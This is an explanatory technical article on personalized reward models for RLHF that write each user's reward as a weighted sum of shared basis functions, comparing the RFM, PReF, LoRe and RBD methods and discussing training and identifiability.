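# Personal reward models built from shared basis functions and per-user weights

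## What does it mean to split a person's reward into shared functions and personal weights?

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, higher for responses that people would like better. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), companies train a reward model on human judgements and then adjust a large language model so that its responses score higher. An ordinary reward model gives a response the same score no matter who will read it.

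In March and April 2025, three research groups proposed a reward model that scores responses separately for each person but shares nearly everything between people. It learns a handful of scoring functions that apply to everybody and describes each person by a list of weights, one per function. Recommender systems have long used this method, called matrix factorization, to predict film ratings. Researchers disagree about whether the weights capture much about real individuals. In *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026) fitted such weights to two collections of real people's choices and, in their set-up, found that the weights did not reliably improve predictions over the shared part of the model alone.

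### One reward for everybody

Grading responses on a numerical scale works badly because raters use the scale differently. Lu and Negahban (2014), in *Individualized Rank Aggregation using Nuclear Norm Regularization*, give this as a reason to collect comparisons, in which a person sees two items and says which one they prefer. For language models, the items are two responses to the same prompt.

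To get from choices back to scores, one has to assume something about how scores produce choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It makes the probability of preferring response y to response y′, given prompt x, depend only on the difference in reward:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A difference of 0 gives 0.50, a difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 4 gives 0.98. Training a reward model means adjusting its parameters to maximize the probability the formula assigns to the choices people made.

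Only differences between rewards matter, so adding 10 to every reward changes nothing, and a reward has no natural zero. The larger the difference between two options' rewards, the more reliably a person picks the same one.

When people disagree, a system that cannot tell them apart will leave some of them unhappy. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a subjective question to which 51% of the audience prefer one answer and 49% the other. The system can always give the majority's answer, which leaves 49% of people unhappy every time, or it can give each answer in proportion to its support, which leaves everybody unhappy about half the time.

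Under the Bradley–Terry model, fitting a single reward to this audience would give a reward difference of ln(0.51/0.49), or about 0.04. Fitting one to an audience in which each person was very nearly indifferent would give the same difference, even though the first audience would gain a great deal from personal treatment and the second almost nothing.

Barreto and colleagues at Google DeepMind illustrate the potential gain with a game. A player picks one of two responses, then a person arrives at random, and the player scores if that person prefers the chosen response. In their example, always picking the majority's favourite wins 51% of rounds. If the player can see the person before choosing, and each person always prefers the same response, the player wins every round. The advantage shrinks when individuals are less consistent, and it disappears when everyone tends to prefer the same response.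 In that last case, they add, a model that distinguishes between people generally needs more training data to do as well as one that doesn't.

*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues, 2025) notes that training a separate reward model for each person would typically take thousands of comparisons from every user. Users won't provide that many, so a workable personal reward has to be learned mostly from other people's data.

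### The formula

The factorized reward model borrows by writing person u's reward as a weighted sum:

r_u(x, y) = Σ_k w_uk φ_k(x, y), with k running from 1 to K

Here x is the prompt, y the response, and r_u(x, y) the reward of that response for person u. Each φ_k is a basis reward function (basis function for short), which takes a prompt and a response and returns a number that is the same for everybody. The weight w_uk determines how strongly, and in which direction, person u's reward depends on φ_k. A negative weight means the person likes a response less when φ_k is high. The K weights form the person's weight vector w_u, and K, the number of basis functions, is the rank of the model.

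The weights depend only on the person u, and the basis functions depend only on the prompt x and the response y. So two people with the same weights have the same reward for every response, and a person's weights stay the same from one prompt to the next. The basis functions can be arbitrarily complicated. The literature often calls these models "linear", which refers only to how the weights combine the basis functions.

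Putting the sum into the Bradley–Terry model gives the probability that person u prefers y to y′:

P_u(y preferred to y′) = σ( Σ_k w_uk [φ_k(x, y) − φ_k(x, y′)] )

Suppose K = 2, with one function that scores detail and another that scores warmth. Someone asks how to sleep before an exam. Response A is thorough but a little dry, and scores (3, 1). Response B is short and kind, and scores (1, 2). A scores 2 higher on detail and 1 lower on warmth. Three people, Ana, Ben and Carla, read both responses.

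| Person | Weights (detail, warmth) | Reward of A | Reward of B | Difference | Probability of preferring A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0.5) | 3.5 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 0.82 |
| Ben | (−0.5, 1) | −0.5 | 1.5 | −2.0 | 0.12 |
| Carla | (0.5, 1) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.50 |

Ben's weight on detail is negative because he finds it tiresome. Carla likes both warmth and detail, and the two cancel out for this pair, but she will usually choose a response that is warmer and no less detailed. The average of the three probabilities is 0.48, so a single reward for all three people would give A and B nearly equal scores, although Ana and Ben both have clear preferences.

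Doubling Ana's weights to (2, 1) would not change how she ranks any set of responses, but it would raise her probability of preferring A from 0.82 to 0.95. The relative sizes of the weights therefore describe what she wants, and their overall size describes how consistently she chooses it.

The labels "detail" and "warmth" are only for this example. A model that learns its basis functions from data produces K unnamed outputs. A different set of K functions can yield exactly the same rewards if the weights change to match.

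### People and response pairs as a table

Now give the same three people two more pairs. In the second pair, the first response leads by one point on each quality. In the third, the two responses are equally detailed and the first is two points warmer. The reward differences are:

| | Pair 1: lead of (2, −1) | Pair 2: lead of (1, 1) | Pair 3: lead of (0, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
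| Ben | −2.0 | 0.5 | 2.0 |
| Carla | 0 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

Carla's row is redundant because her weight vector equals 0.8 times Ana's plus 0.6 times Ben's, so each entry in her row is the same combination of their entries. In the first column, for example, her entry is 0.8 × 1.5 − 0.6 × 2.0 = 0. The same would hold for any additional pair.

This is what it means for the table to have low rank. With U people and M pairs, call the table of reward differences D. It is the product of two smaller tables:

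D = W F

W has U rows and K columns, and each row is one person's weight vector. F has K rows and M columns, and each column gives, for one pair of responses, the first response's value on each basis function minus the second's. Every row of D is a weighted sum of the K rows of F. The rank of D, the number of linearly independent rows, is therefore at most K, however many people and pairs there are. For 1,000 people, 10,000 pairs and K = 5, D has ten million entries, while W and F together have 55,000.

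The redundancy may also make it possible to predict a person's preferences from little data. Once we know Ana's and Ben's preferences from many comparisons, a few answers from Carla may be enough to locate her relative to them, which then determines her preferences on all the remaining pairs.

The bound on the rank applies to reward differences, but not to the probabilities that the logistic function produces from them. The probabilities for the nine entries above form a matrix of rank 3. Shenfeld and colleagues therefore place the low-rank product inside the logistic function, as P = σ(ΛᵀΦ) in their notation, and identify the learning task as logistic matrix factorization. Real data also don't include the probabilities. They consist of single choices, each recorded as a one or a zero, and Carla's entry for the first pair would be equally likely to be either. Most of the table is blank because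 each person judges only a few pairs.

### From film ratings to comparisons

Koren, Bell and Volinsky (2009) described a predecessor of this model in *Matrix Factorization Techniques for Recommender Systems*. Similar methods had recently come to dominate the Netflix Prize, a public contest in predicting film ratings. They give each film and each viewer a vector of factors of the same length, then estimate the viewer's rating by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Their illustration uses two factors, one running from serious to escapist and the other from films aimed at women to films aimed at men. Based on the position of a fictitious viewer, Gus, along these two axes, the model predicts that he will love *Dumb and Dumber*, hate *The Color Purple* and find *Braveheart* average.

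Matrix factorization infers those axes, its 20 to 100 factors, from the ratings alone. Koren and colleagues contrast this with the Music Genome Project behind the radio service Pandora, where trained analysts scored each song on hundreds of musical characteristics. They say some of the inferred factors correspond to obvious dimensions, such as comedy versus drama, while others are completely uninterpretable.

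Before applying the factors, the fuller model from Koren and colleagues adds a constant for each viewer, since some people are harsh graders, and a constant for each film, since nearly everyone likes some films better than others. They found that these constants tend to account for much of the variation in ratings. When a viewer compares two films, the viewer's constant cancels because it shifts both ratings equally, but the films' constants remain. Their counterpart in a factorized reward model is the population direction, the reward that results from giving everyone the same shared weights. A model can predict choices rather well from that part alone, so Eldagla and colleagues split each weight vector into a shared term and a personal one before asking what the personal term contributes.

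In the same year, Rendle, Freudenthaler and colleagues (2009) moved from ratings to comparisons in *BPR*. They used clicks and purchases, and assumed that a person prefers an item they have chosen to one they have not. They kept the two tables of vectors and trained them so that the logistic function of the score difference predicted these preferences. This is the formula given above, with items in place of responses.

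Some years later, Lu and Negahban proved that, under the Bradley–Terry assumption, a low-rank table of scores can be recovered from about as many comparisons as established methods need ratings. Comparisons don't determine the zero point of a person's scores, so they require each person's scores to sum to zero. Park, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Preference Completion*, explain the low rank by supposing that each user judges by a small set of features that all the items share. For U users, N items and K features, they show that roughly K(1 + N/U) comparisons per user suffice, up to logarithmic factors, and that no algorithm can manage with substantially fewer. With as many users as items, that is about 2K comparisons per user, whereas the number needed to learn one user's scores in isolation grows with the number of items.

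### Weighted features in robotics

Roboticists arrived at the same weighted sum in a different way. *Inducing Structure in Reward Learning by Learning Features* (Bobu, Wiggert and colleagues, 2022) describes work dating back to the early 2000s in which an engineer lists the task features that might matter and the robot learns only their weights. *Learning from Richer Human Guidance* (2018) is a typical example. Its seven features for a simulated car include distance to the lane centre, distance to other cars, speed and a penalty for reversing, and a user's comparisons between pairs of trajectories determine the weights.

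The reward model then depends on the engineer's list of features. Bobu and colleagues consider it impossible, for most real tasks, to name every relevant feature in advance. A list that is too coarse can also hide differences between people. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) recall an earlier driving study in which participants ended up with similar reward functions, and suggest that telling drivers apart may take more expressive features. They kept four hand-written features and trained a small neural network to learn a fifth from each participant's own answers. Adding the fifth feature improved prediction for 14 of the 15 drivers in their study, by 2% to 21%. But the network had to learn this feature separately for each driver, from 70 of that driver's comparisons, and nothing it learned from one driver helped with the next.

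Recommender systems thus learned their features jointly from all users but stored them separately for each item. The robotics features were functions that could score new situations, but people wrote them by hand or fitted them to one person at a time.

### Replacing the item table with a neural network

In a film catalogue, each item has a row of factors that the system looks up. For a language model, the items are all possible pairs of prompt and response. Bose, Xiong and colleagues (2025) estimate in *LoRe* that there are on the order of V^L of these, where V is the number of tokens (word fragments) in the model's vocabulary and L is the maximum text length in tokens. At the lower end of the figures they quote, 32,000 tokens and a length of 2,048, V^L has more than nine thousand digits. Park and colleagues' ratio of items to users, N/U, is then far too large for any feasible data collection.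 Nearly every response that a language model writes is also new, so even a gigantic table would have no row for it. Koren and colleagues called the difficulty with newcomers to a catalogue the cold start problem, and here it affects almost every item.

The solution is to compute the item's factors from its text. A neural network takes the prompt and response and outputs K numbers, φ_1(x, y) to φ_K(x, y), even for text that no rater has seen. Bose and colleagues describe the simplest way to build one. They start with a pretrained reward model, which gives one score for everybody, and remove its last layer. The remaining network turns a prompt and response into an embedding e(x, y), a long vector of internal activations. They then learn a matrix A with K rows and set φ(x, y) = A e(x, y), which gives K numbers where the old last layer gave one. They also allow for a small neural network in place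 of A, and for light retraining of the earlier layers. Barreto and colleagues did much the same to Gemma 1.1 2B, a small language model from Google, and trained the whole network.

The users' weights remain in a table, with one row for each person who supplied comparisons. A new user gets a row by answering a few comparisons while the network stays fixed.

Barreto and colleagues say the other two proposals are concurrent with their own and use the same architecture under different names. Shenfeld and colleagues are at MIT and Boston University, and Bose and colleagues are at Meta and the University of Washington.

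| | Reward-feature model (RFM) | PReF | LoRe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source | Barreto and colleagues | Shenfeld and colleagues | Bose and colleagues |
| Name for the basis functions | reward features | base reward functions | reward basis |
| Symbol for a person's weights | w_h | λ_i | w_i |
| Symbol for the rank K | d | J | B |
| Permitted weights | any real numbers | any real numbers | non-negative, summing to one |

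All three learn both the reward functions and each user's weights from comparisons, without needing raters to explain their choices. Earlier attempts to combine several rewards for a language model started from qualities that developers had picked beforehand, such as helpfulness and harmlessness, and assumed that the user's weights were known.

The last row of the table shows the only real difference in the formula. LoRe's simplex constraint excludes Ben, because his weight on detail is negative. LoRe can still describe him if one of its basis functions rewards brevity, but it then needs three basis functions to reproduce the rewards of Ana, Ben and Carla exactly, while the other two models need two.

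## How are the basis functions and the weights learned together?

The training data is a list of comparisons. Each entry records a person u, a prompt x, the response y⁺ that the person preferred and the response y⁻ that they rejected. We have to learn both the basis functions and the weights from these comparisons, since we start with neither. If we already had the basis functions, standard logistic regression would reliably find each person's weights. We could also train the functions almost like an ordinary reward model if we knew the weights.

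### The joint objective

Number the comparisons n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let u(n) be the person who made comparison n. The loss is the negative log-likelihood of all the choices under the Bradley–Terry model:

L(φ, w) = − Σ_n log σ( Σ_k w_u(n)k [φ_k(x_n, y_n⁺) − φ_k(x_n, y_n⁻)] ), where σ is the logistic function

Training adjusts the functions φ and the weight vectors w_1 to w_U together to minimize the loss L. A choice the model gives a probability of 0.9 adds 0.11 to the loss, a choice at 0.5 adds 0.69, and a choice at 0.1 adds 2.30.

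Barreto and colleagues print this loss without the σ, so it takes the logarithm of the reward difference. That logarithm is undefined when the model ranks a pair incorrectly, because the difference is then negative. Their general definition of the loss includes σ, and they describe fitting a new person's weights as logistic regression, so the omission looks like a notation error.

Each training step uses the functions' current scores to update the user's weights, and the current weights to update the functions. Take Ben from the earlier example, with weights w = (−0.5, 1) on detail and warmth, and suppose he picks response B over response A. The difference vector is f = (−2, 1), and the model gives his choice a probability p of 0.88. A gradient step, which is a small move that lowers the loss, changes his weights in proportion to (1 − p)f = (−0.24, 0.12), so detail counts against a response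 slightly more than before. The same step changes f in proportion to (1 − p)w = (−0.06, 0.12), so the functions will score B a little less detailed and a little warmer relative to A. If Ben had picked A, both changes would have been in the opposite direction and about seven times as large, because the model gave that choice a probability of only 0.12.

Ben's choice therefore also changes the functions that determine Ana's and Carla's rewards. This is how people with few comparisons benefit from everybody else's.

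### Why the joint problem is harder than either half

A loss is convex if, between any two settings of the unknowns, it never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends. Any minimum that training finds is then the lowest one. The function −log σ(z) is convex in z. With the basis functions fixed, z is a weighted sum of known numbers, so the loss is convex in the weights. With the weights fixed, it is convex in the outputs of φ for the same reason. (It isn't convex in the internal parameters of a deep network, but that is true of ordinary reward models too.)

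The loss is not convex when the weights and basis functions can both change, because it depends on their product. With one person, one comparison and one basis function, the loss is log(1 + e^(−wf)). It is 0.02 both at w = f = 2 and at w = f = −2, since the product is the same. Halfway between these two points, w and f are both 0 and the loss is 0.69. The gradient there is also zero, so a model that started at that point would never move.

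Shenfeld and colleagues expect many local minima, strong sensitivity to the starting point, and solutions with "trivial or uninformative user vectors". If everyone ends up with nearly the same weights, for example, the model ranks responses much as a single shared reward would. Training can also fail if two basis functions start out identical and each person gives both the same weight. The two functions then receive the same updates and stay identical, so the model effectively has one fewer function. Random starting values break such ties, but the result can then depend on the values drawn.

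Lu and Negahban avoided the difficulty for a fixed catalogue of items by optimizing the whole table of scores directly, with a convex penalty that favours low rank, but this approach can't be used for free text.

One can also alternate between the two convex halves of the problem. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies the weighted sum to generated images. It fits every user's weights with the scoring functions fixed, then updates the functions with the weights fixed, and repeats. The networks that encode images and text stay frozen throughout. If each step minimizes the loss over the part it updates, the loss never increases. But the procedure can still stop at a point where changing only the weights or only the functions wouldn't reduce the loss, even though changing both would, as at w = f = 0 above.

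### RFM: training the whole network by gradient descent

Barreto and colleagues started from Gemma's pretrained parameters and replaced the final layer with K outputs. Each gradient step on the joint loss adjusted the whole network and the raters' weights together. They did not adapt their training procedure to the problem.

Barreto and colleagues ran 6,000 such steps on batches of 32 comparisons, or about three passes over the 60,829 comparisons in UltraFeedback, a public collection of prompts and responses. They set aside a tenth of the data to choose which version of the network to use. Each time a comparison came up, the program picked one of the simulated raters at random and computed that rater's choice from a formula.

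Training the network jointly with the weights is more demanding than fitting personal weights to an ordinary reward model's internal features. But in the reported tests, features learned without distinguishing between raters were not good enough.

The model can also share too little between raters. If K is as large as the number of raters, each rater can have their own function, with a weight of 1 on it and 0 on the rest. Barreto and colleagues warn that a model with too many functions and parameters may in effect become a set of independent reward models, one per rater. They recommend limiting the model's size or adding a penalty, and they credit PReF with addressing the optimization problem itself.

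### PReF: starting from a singular value decomposition

A singular value decomposition (SVD) breaks a table of numbers into simple patterns. Each pattern is a column of scores for the people multiplied by a row of scores for the pairs, with a number that gives the pattern's size. Keeping the K largest patterns yields the closest table of rank K, as measured by squared error. Shenfeld and colleagues use this to choose a starting point:

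1. Put the choices in a table with one row per person and one column per pair of responses. An entry is 1 if the person preferred the first response and 0 if they preferred the second.
2. Compute the K largest patterns, or an approximation to them if many entries are missing.
3. Multiply both sets of scores by the square root of the pattern's size. The people's scores become the starting weights, and the pairs' scores become targets for the basis functions.
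4. Train a neural network to reproduce these targets from the text of the prompt and responses, using squared error.
5. Adjust the network and the weights together to minimize the joint loss, plus a penalty on the squared size of the weights.

Suppose Ana and Carla prefer the first response in all three pairs from the earlier example, and Ben does so in the last two. With K = 2, the decomposition gives:

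| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 | Pair 3 | Starting weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1.04, 0.28) |
| Ben | 0 | 1 | 1 | (0.76, −0.76) |
| Carla | 1 | 1 | 1 | (1.04, 0.28) |
| Target for the basis functions | (0.76, 0.76) | (1.04, −0.28) | (1.04, −0.28) | |

The three share the first pattern, and the second sets Ben apart. Before any training on the joint loss, the people who chose alike have the same weights, and Ben's differ.

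The starting point is still rough because the SVD reproduces the table's zeros and ones, which the model then passes through σ as if they were reward differences. For example, multiplying Ben's weights by the target for pair 1 gives 0, the correct table entry. But a reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 0.50, although Ben chose the second response. The entries of 1 become probabilities of only 0.73. Step 5 corrects these probabilities.

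In that last step, Shenfeld and colleagues found that either the weights or the function values tended to grow large, which hurt the results. They say this happens because different combinations of functions and weights can give the same rewards. For instance, dividing all weights by ten and multiplying all functions by ten changes no prediction. They address this with the L2 penalty on the weights, which has a coefficient of 0.02.

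This penalty can't fix the scale by itself, because the model could keep shrinking the weights and enlarging the functions, which would push the penalty towards zero without changing the rewards. Two things probably limit this drift. Training is short, at 500 steps on one dataset and 1,000 on the other, and it starts from factors that the square roots have balanced.

To test whether the SVD and the penalty matter, Shenfeld and colleagues trained ten models with different random seeds on the same data. They then repeated this with random starting vectors in place of the SVD, and again without the penalty. Without the SVD, performance varied far more from seed to seed, especially for people who were not in the training data. Removing the penalty also increased the variation, which they attribute to the model overfitting to chance patterns in the training choices. The experiment supports their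 view that training is unstable without these measures. But simulated people made the training choices, so the size of the benefit on human choices is unknown.

### LoRe: a linear map on frozen embeddings

Bose and colleagues reduce the number of unknowns instead. The pretrained reward model that supplies the embeddings, of 4,096 numbers each, never changes. Training fits only the weights and the matrix A, which maps embeddings to function values. Write Δ for the embedding of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one, and n_u for the number of comparisons from person u. The objective is to minimize

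Σ_u (1/n_u) Σ_(comparisons by u) log(1 + e^(−w_u · AΔ)), with every w_uk ≥ 0 and Σ_k w_uk = 1

The term log(1 + e^(−z)) equals −log σ(z). The factor 1/n_u averages the loss within each person before the sum across people. With a linear map, the problem is convex in A when the weights are fixed, and in the weights when A is fixed, but it is generally not convex in both together because the loss depends on their product.

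Bose and colleagues fit A with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, and choose K between 2 and 50 according to accuracy on comparisons they have set aside. Eldagla and colleagues, who used the code that accompanies LoRe, describe how it enforces the simplex constraint. Each person has K unrestricted numbers s_1 to s_K, and the weights are

w_k = e^(s_k) / Σ_j e^(s_j)

These are always positive and sum to one, whatever the values of s. The code alternates between updating the weights and updating the basis.

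The code also has an optional penalty that keeps the basis close to the scoring direction of the pretrained reward model. Eldagla and colleagues found that this penalty used the wrong vector, because the loading routine had dropped the model's scoring layer and the code took a column from an internal layer instead. They switched the penalty off for their comparison, which gives the objective that Bose and colleagues published.

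That objective doesn't penalize the size of A, and even a linear map can have more unknowns than there are training comparisons. Bose and colleagues trained on 643 participants from PRISM, a dataset in which people from 75 countries gave feedback on conversations with language models. With K = 5, A would have 20,480 entries and the participants would have 3,215 weights, but they supplied only about 2,500 training comparisons in total.

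Eldagla and colleagues compared LoRe with their own method on Community Alignment, a dataset of choices made by people from five countries. LoRe fitted 99.5% of the training comparisons correctly and their method only 72.5%, but their method did better on new comparisons. They attribute the difference to regularization (penalties that discourage extreme solutions) rather than to how many preferences each model can represent.

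### RBD: shared weights plus a personal deviation

Their method, Reward Basis Decomposition (RBD), also fits a linear map on frozen embeddings but writes each person's weights as a sum:

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

Here w̄ is the same for everybody and δ_u is the personal deviation. All of these can be positive or negative. Because the map is linear, any weight vector w corresponds to a single direction Aᵀw in the space of embeddings, and a response's reward is its embedding multiplied by that direction. RBD penalizes the length of these directions. With N comparisons in total and U people, the loss is

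−(1/N) Σ_(all comparisons) log σ( (w̄ + δ_u) · AΔ ) + λ_pop ‖Aᵀw̄‖² + λ_δ (1/U) Σ_u ‖Aᵀδ_u‖²

The coefficients λ_pop and λ_δ separately control the size of the population direction and the personal deviations. Unlike PReF's penalty, RBD's penalties can't be reduced by shrinking the weights and enlarging A to compensate, because they depend only on the products of the two.

The penalties also determine how the weights are divided between w̄ and δ_u. Without them, one could add any vector to w̄, subtract it from every δ_u, and get the same rewards. Minimizing the two penalties over all such shifts makes the average δ_u equal to λ_pop/λ_δ times w̄. Eldagla and colleagues chose 0.01 for λ_pop and 10 for λ_δ, so at the minimum the average δ_u is a thousandth of w̄, and w̄ captures almost all of what people have in common.

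The personal terms were not useful on real choices even when this strong penalty on deviations was removed entirely, so the penalty alone does not explain why they didn't help.

Training proceeds in three stages:

1. Draw random starting values and rescale A so that the initial reward differences have a standard deviation of 1. With 4,096 coordinates, they could otherwise be so large that σ is almost exactly 0 or 1 and gradients vanish. A pair that the random start happened to rank correctly by 10 points would have a factor 1 − p of only 0.00005.
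2. Adjust A, w̄ and every δ_u together by gradient descent.
3. Stop when the loss on a separate validation set no longer improves.

Eldagla and colleagues chose the penalties and the learning rate from 33 runs with K = 8, then used the chosen values for every other K. Changing only the random start moved validation accuracy by about 0.03 up or down, while neighbouring penalty settings differed by about 0.001. They therefore gave every setting the same start, so that they wouldn't choose a setting just because it had a lucky one.

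A later check showed that some apparent instability comes from stopping training too early. Eldagla and colleagues fitted the model to data from 941 people ten times, each from a different random start, and compared the resulting population directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. After 1,500 steps the average cosine was 0.82, as if there were several solutions. After 10,000 steps it was 0.9999. Accuracy on new comparisons rose only from 0.680 to 0.681 between those two points.

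The RBD fit was an easier problem than the one Shenfeld and colleagues studied, so this doesn't refute their finding. Its personal directions were nearly identical to the population direction. When all deviations are close to zero, the loss depends almost entirely on Aᵀw̄, and finding that one direction is an ordinary penalized logistic regression with a single minimum. When personal weights account for much of the data, the starting point could still matter after long training.

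One version of the image model in *Personalize at Test Time* has the same split. It assumes that personal deviations follow a normal distribution with mean zero and variance one, which is equivalent to penalizing their squares. *Personalize at Test Time* recommends this version for users who have given only a few comparisons, because their weights would otherwise fit the noise in their answers.

None of these procedures records how certain a weight is. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026) argues that earlier factorized models represent each person as a single point and estimate each person's weights in isolation. RBD's shared term partly addresses the second criticism but not the first. Other researchers learn good starting weights for new users, or train an encoder that computes a range of plausible weights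 from a person's answers.

### Rater identifiers and overlapping judgements

All four procedures require a record of which comparisons came from the same person. Barreto and colleagues consider this a small demand, because an arbitrary number for each rater is enough and the people who collect the data already know which comparisons each rater made.

PReF also needs several people to judge the same pair of responses. If every pair had only one judge, each column of the table would have a single entry. We could then give everybody the same weight and set each pair's value to match its one entry. This would reproduce every choice in the table with K = 1, so the table by itself would contain no evidence that people differ. When Ana and Ben judge the same pair and disagree, no single value for that pair can fit both choices if they have the same weight.

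According to Shenfeld and colleagues, most available datasets lack this overlap, which makes the learning problem ill-posed, meaning the data do not determine an answer. PRISM is one such dataset, because its participants held their own conversations. To use it, they had GPT-4o play 1,500 of the participants, based on the profiles those participants had filled in. They sampled 50 of these simulated people for each of 2,262 response pairs, which produced about 110,000 choices but still filled only 3% of the table. In their other dataset, 84 invented people with two traits each, such as a taste for formal and concise answers, all judged the same 100 pairs.

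Bose et al. and Eldagla et al. were nevertheless able to train on PRISM's original human choices because their basis functions depend on the text. Suppose Ana judges one pair of responses and Ben judges another, and the embeddings differ in a similar way within each pair. The linear map must then give both pairs similar values, so comparing their choices can show whether Ana and Ben disagree. Overlap therefore seems essential for the SVD but only helpful for the joint loss. Text can replace overlap only to the extent that the embeddings place pairs close together when people would judge them by the same qualities.

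Overlap also helps prevent a model from appearing personalized when it isn't. Eldagla and colleagues had all simulated users judge the same pool of responses in the artificial dataset they built to test their method. If each user had judged only responses written for them and responses written for someone else, one shared function could have scored well by detecting whether a text had been tailored to anyone.

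### Counting people equally or counting comparisons equally

PReF and RBD count every comparison equally, so people influence the result in proportion to how much data they provide. LoRe's factor of 1/n_u gives every person the same influence. Suppose Ana has made 200 comparisons, and Ben and Carla 10 each. Ana accounts for 91% of the total in PReF and RBD but only a third in LoRe, where each of Ben's comparisons counts as much as 20 of hers.

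Whether the loss counts comparisons equally or people equally doesn't change anyone's weights if the basis functions are fixed and there is no penalty, because multiplying a person's entire loss by a constant doesn't move its minimum. The choice does affect which functions the model learns. When comparisons count equally, a quality that only Ben cares about has little effect on the loss, and the K functions will mostly describe distinctions that matter to Ana. Counting people equally gives Ben's concerns more influence, but it also amplifies the noise in his ten answers.

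With a penalty, the weighting directly affects personal weights. In RBD, each additional comparison gives a person's own data more influence, while the penalty on their deviation stays the same, so someone with five comparisons stays close to the population direction and someone with 500 can move away from it. If RBD averaged within each person first, both would be equally free to deviate, even though five comparisons are much weaker evidence.

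Bose and colleagues describe their objective as maximum likelihood, which is strictly true only if everyone supplies the same number of comparisons. Everyone did in two of their three experiments, with 45 comparisons per person in one and 100 or 150 in the other. The weighting could have affected their results only on PRISM, where the number varied. Comparing LoRe with RBD doesn't isolate the effect of the weighting, because the two methods also differ in their penalties and in whether a person's weights can be negative.

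## Does the data determine the individual basis functions?

Even unlimited comparisons would not determine the individual functions. In the earlier example, we could replace detail and warmth with their sum and their difference. Response A's scores would change from (3, 1) to (4, 2), and response B's from (1, 2) to (3, −1). If we also changed the weights as shown below, everyone's rewards would stay the same.

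| Person | Weights on detail and warmth | Weights on their sum and difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | (1, 0.5) | (0.75, 0.25) |
| Ben | (−0.5, 1) | (0.25, −0.75) |
| Carla | (0.5, 1) | (0.75, −0.25) |

Ana's reward for A, for example, is still 3 + 0.5 = 3.5. Only Ben has a negative weight in the first set of weights, while in the second Ben and Carla both have one and Ana doesn't. None of their choices could be evidence for one set over the other.

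### Why any invertible mixture fits equally well

Write the K basis functions as a column φ and a person's weights as a column w, so that the reward is wᵀφ. Let R be any K × K matrix that has an inverse, meaning that the mixing can be undone. Replace φ with Rφ and w with (R⁻¹)ᵀw. The new reward is

wᵀR⁻¹Rφ = wᵀφ

so every reward and every predicted choice is unchanged. The network can produce Rφ as easily as φ, because its last step is linear and can absorb R. Shenfeld and colleagues and Eldagla and colleagues both point out this ambiguity in their own models. R has K² entries, so with K = 8 there are 64 numbers that the predictions leave open.

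R doesn't change each person's reward or the space that the functions span, which is the set of all their weighted sums. The data can determine both, up to terms that cancel in comparisons, but determining the space also requires people's weights to vary in K independent directions. If everyone had the same weights, the comparisons would determine one function and leave the other K − 1 completely undetermined.

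The data also doesn't determine how similar two people's weight vectors are. Ana's and Ben's weights on detail and warmth are perpendicular, with a cosine of 0. If we multiply the detail function by ten and divide the weights on it by ten, the cosine becomes 0.97, although neither person's preferences have changed. Grouping people by their weight vectors could therefore give different groups after retraining. For the same reason, weights from one training run can't be used with the functions from another.

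The training penalties do not fully remove this freedom. PReF's penalty on the weights stays the same when R is a rotation, so every rotated solution has the same loss. RBD's penalties stay the same for every R, so they remove none of the freedom.

### Terms that depend only on the prompt

Comparisons also can't determine any part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. Both responses in a pair answer the same prompt, so such a term adds the same amount to both rewards and cancels. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) proves this for a single reward function. Adding a function f(x) of the prompt x to the reward multiplies the exponential of every reward for that prompt by e^f(x), which cancels in the ratio that gives the choice probability.

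In a factorized model, each basis function can have its own term f_k(x) that depends only on the prompt. Person u's reward then shifts by Σ_k w_uk f_k(x), which differs between people but is the same for every response to a given prompt. So if Ana's reward is 3.5 for response A and 3 for a response to another prompt, we can't conclude that she would like response A better. Sorting responses to many prompts by φ_k may also partly sort the prompts.

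This matters little for choosing a response, since the ranking for each prompt stays the same. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* also proves that two rewards that differ only by such a term have the same optimal policy in entropy-regularized reinforcement learning, so training a language model on either would ideally give the same result.

Judgements of single responses could determine the level of the rewards. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) considers a model in which each response's value has a mean and a standard deviation, and shows that comparisons alone can't determine both. The probabilities that the value exceeds two fixed thresholds can determine both. But such judgements would only add information about people's rewards, which R doesn't change, so the basis functions would remain just as ambiguous.

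### Does the simplex constraint solve the problem?

Eldagla and colleagues write that removing LoRe's simplex constraint "costs identifiability", meaning that the data no longer determine the individual functions. But they aren't determined with the constraint either. Suppose one person has weights (1, 0) and another has (0, 1). Replace the basis functions with

ψ_1 = 1.125φ_1 − 0.125φ_2

ψ_2 = −0.125φ_1 + 1.125φ_2

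and the weights with (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9). The first person's reward is then

0.9ψ_1 + 0.1ψ_2 = (1.0125 − 0.0125)φ_1 + (−0.1125 + 0.1125)φ_2 = φ_1

as before, and by symmetry the second person's is still φ_2. Both sets of weights are non-negative and sum to one. We could go further and use weights of (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55), with 5.5φ_1 − 4.5φ_2 and its mirror image as the functions. The same two people now look nearly identical.

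This works for any number of functions. Vu Thanh (2024) states in *Low-Rank Matrix Factorizations with Volume-based Constraints and Regularizations* that a factorization with simplex weights is "never identifiable" without further requirements. The proof moves everyone's weights towards 1/K and moves the functions apart to compensate, as in the example. Vu Thanh suggests that simplex weights let a recommender system report that someone behaves 80% like one typical user and 20% like another, but these percentages are arbitrary without further requirements.

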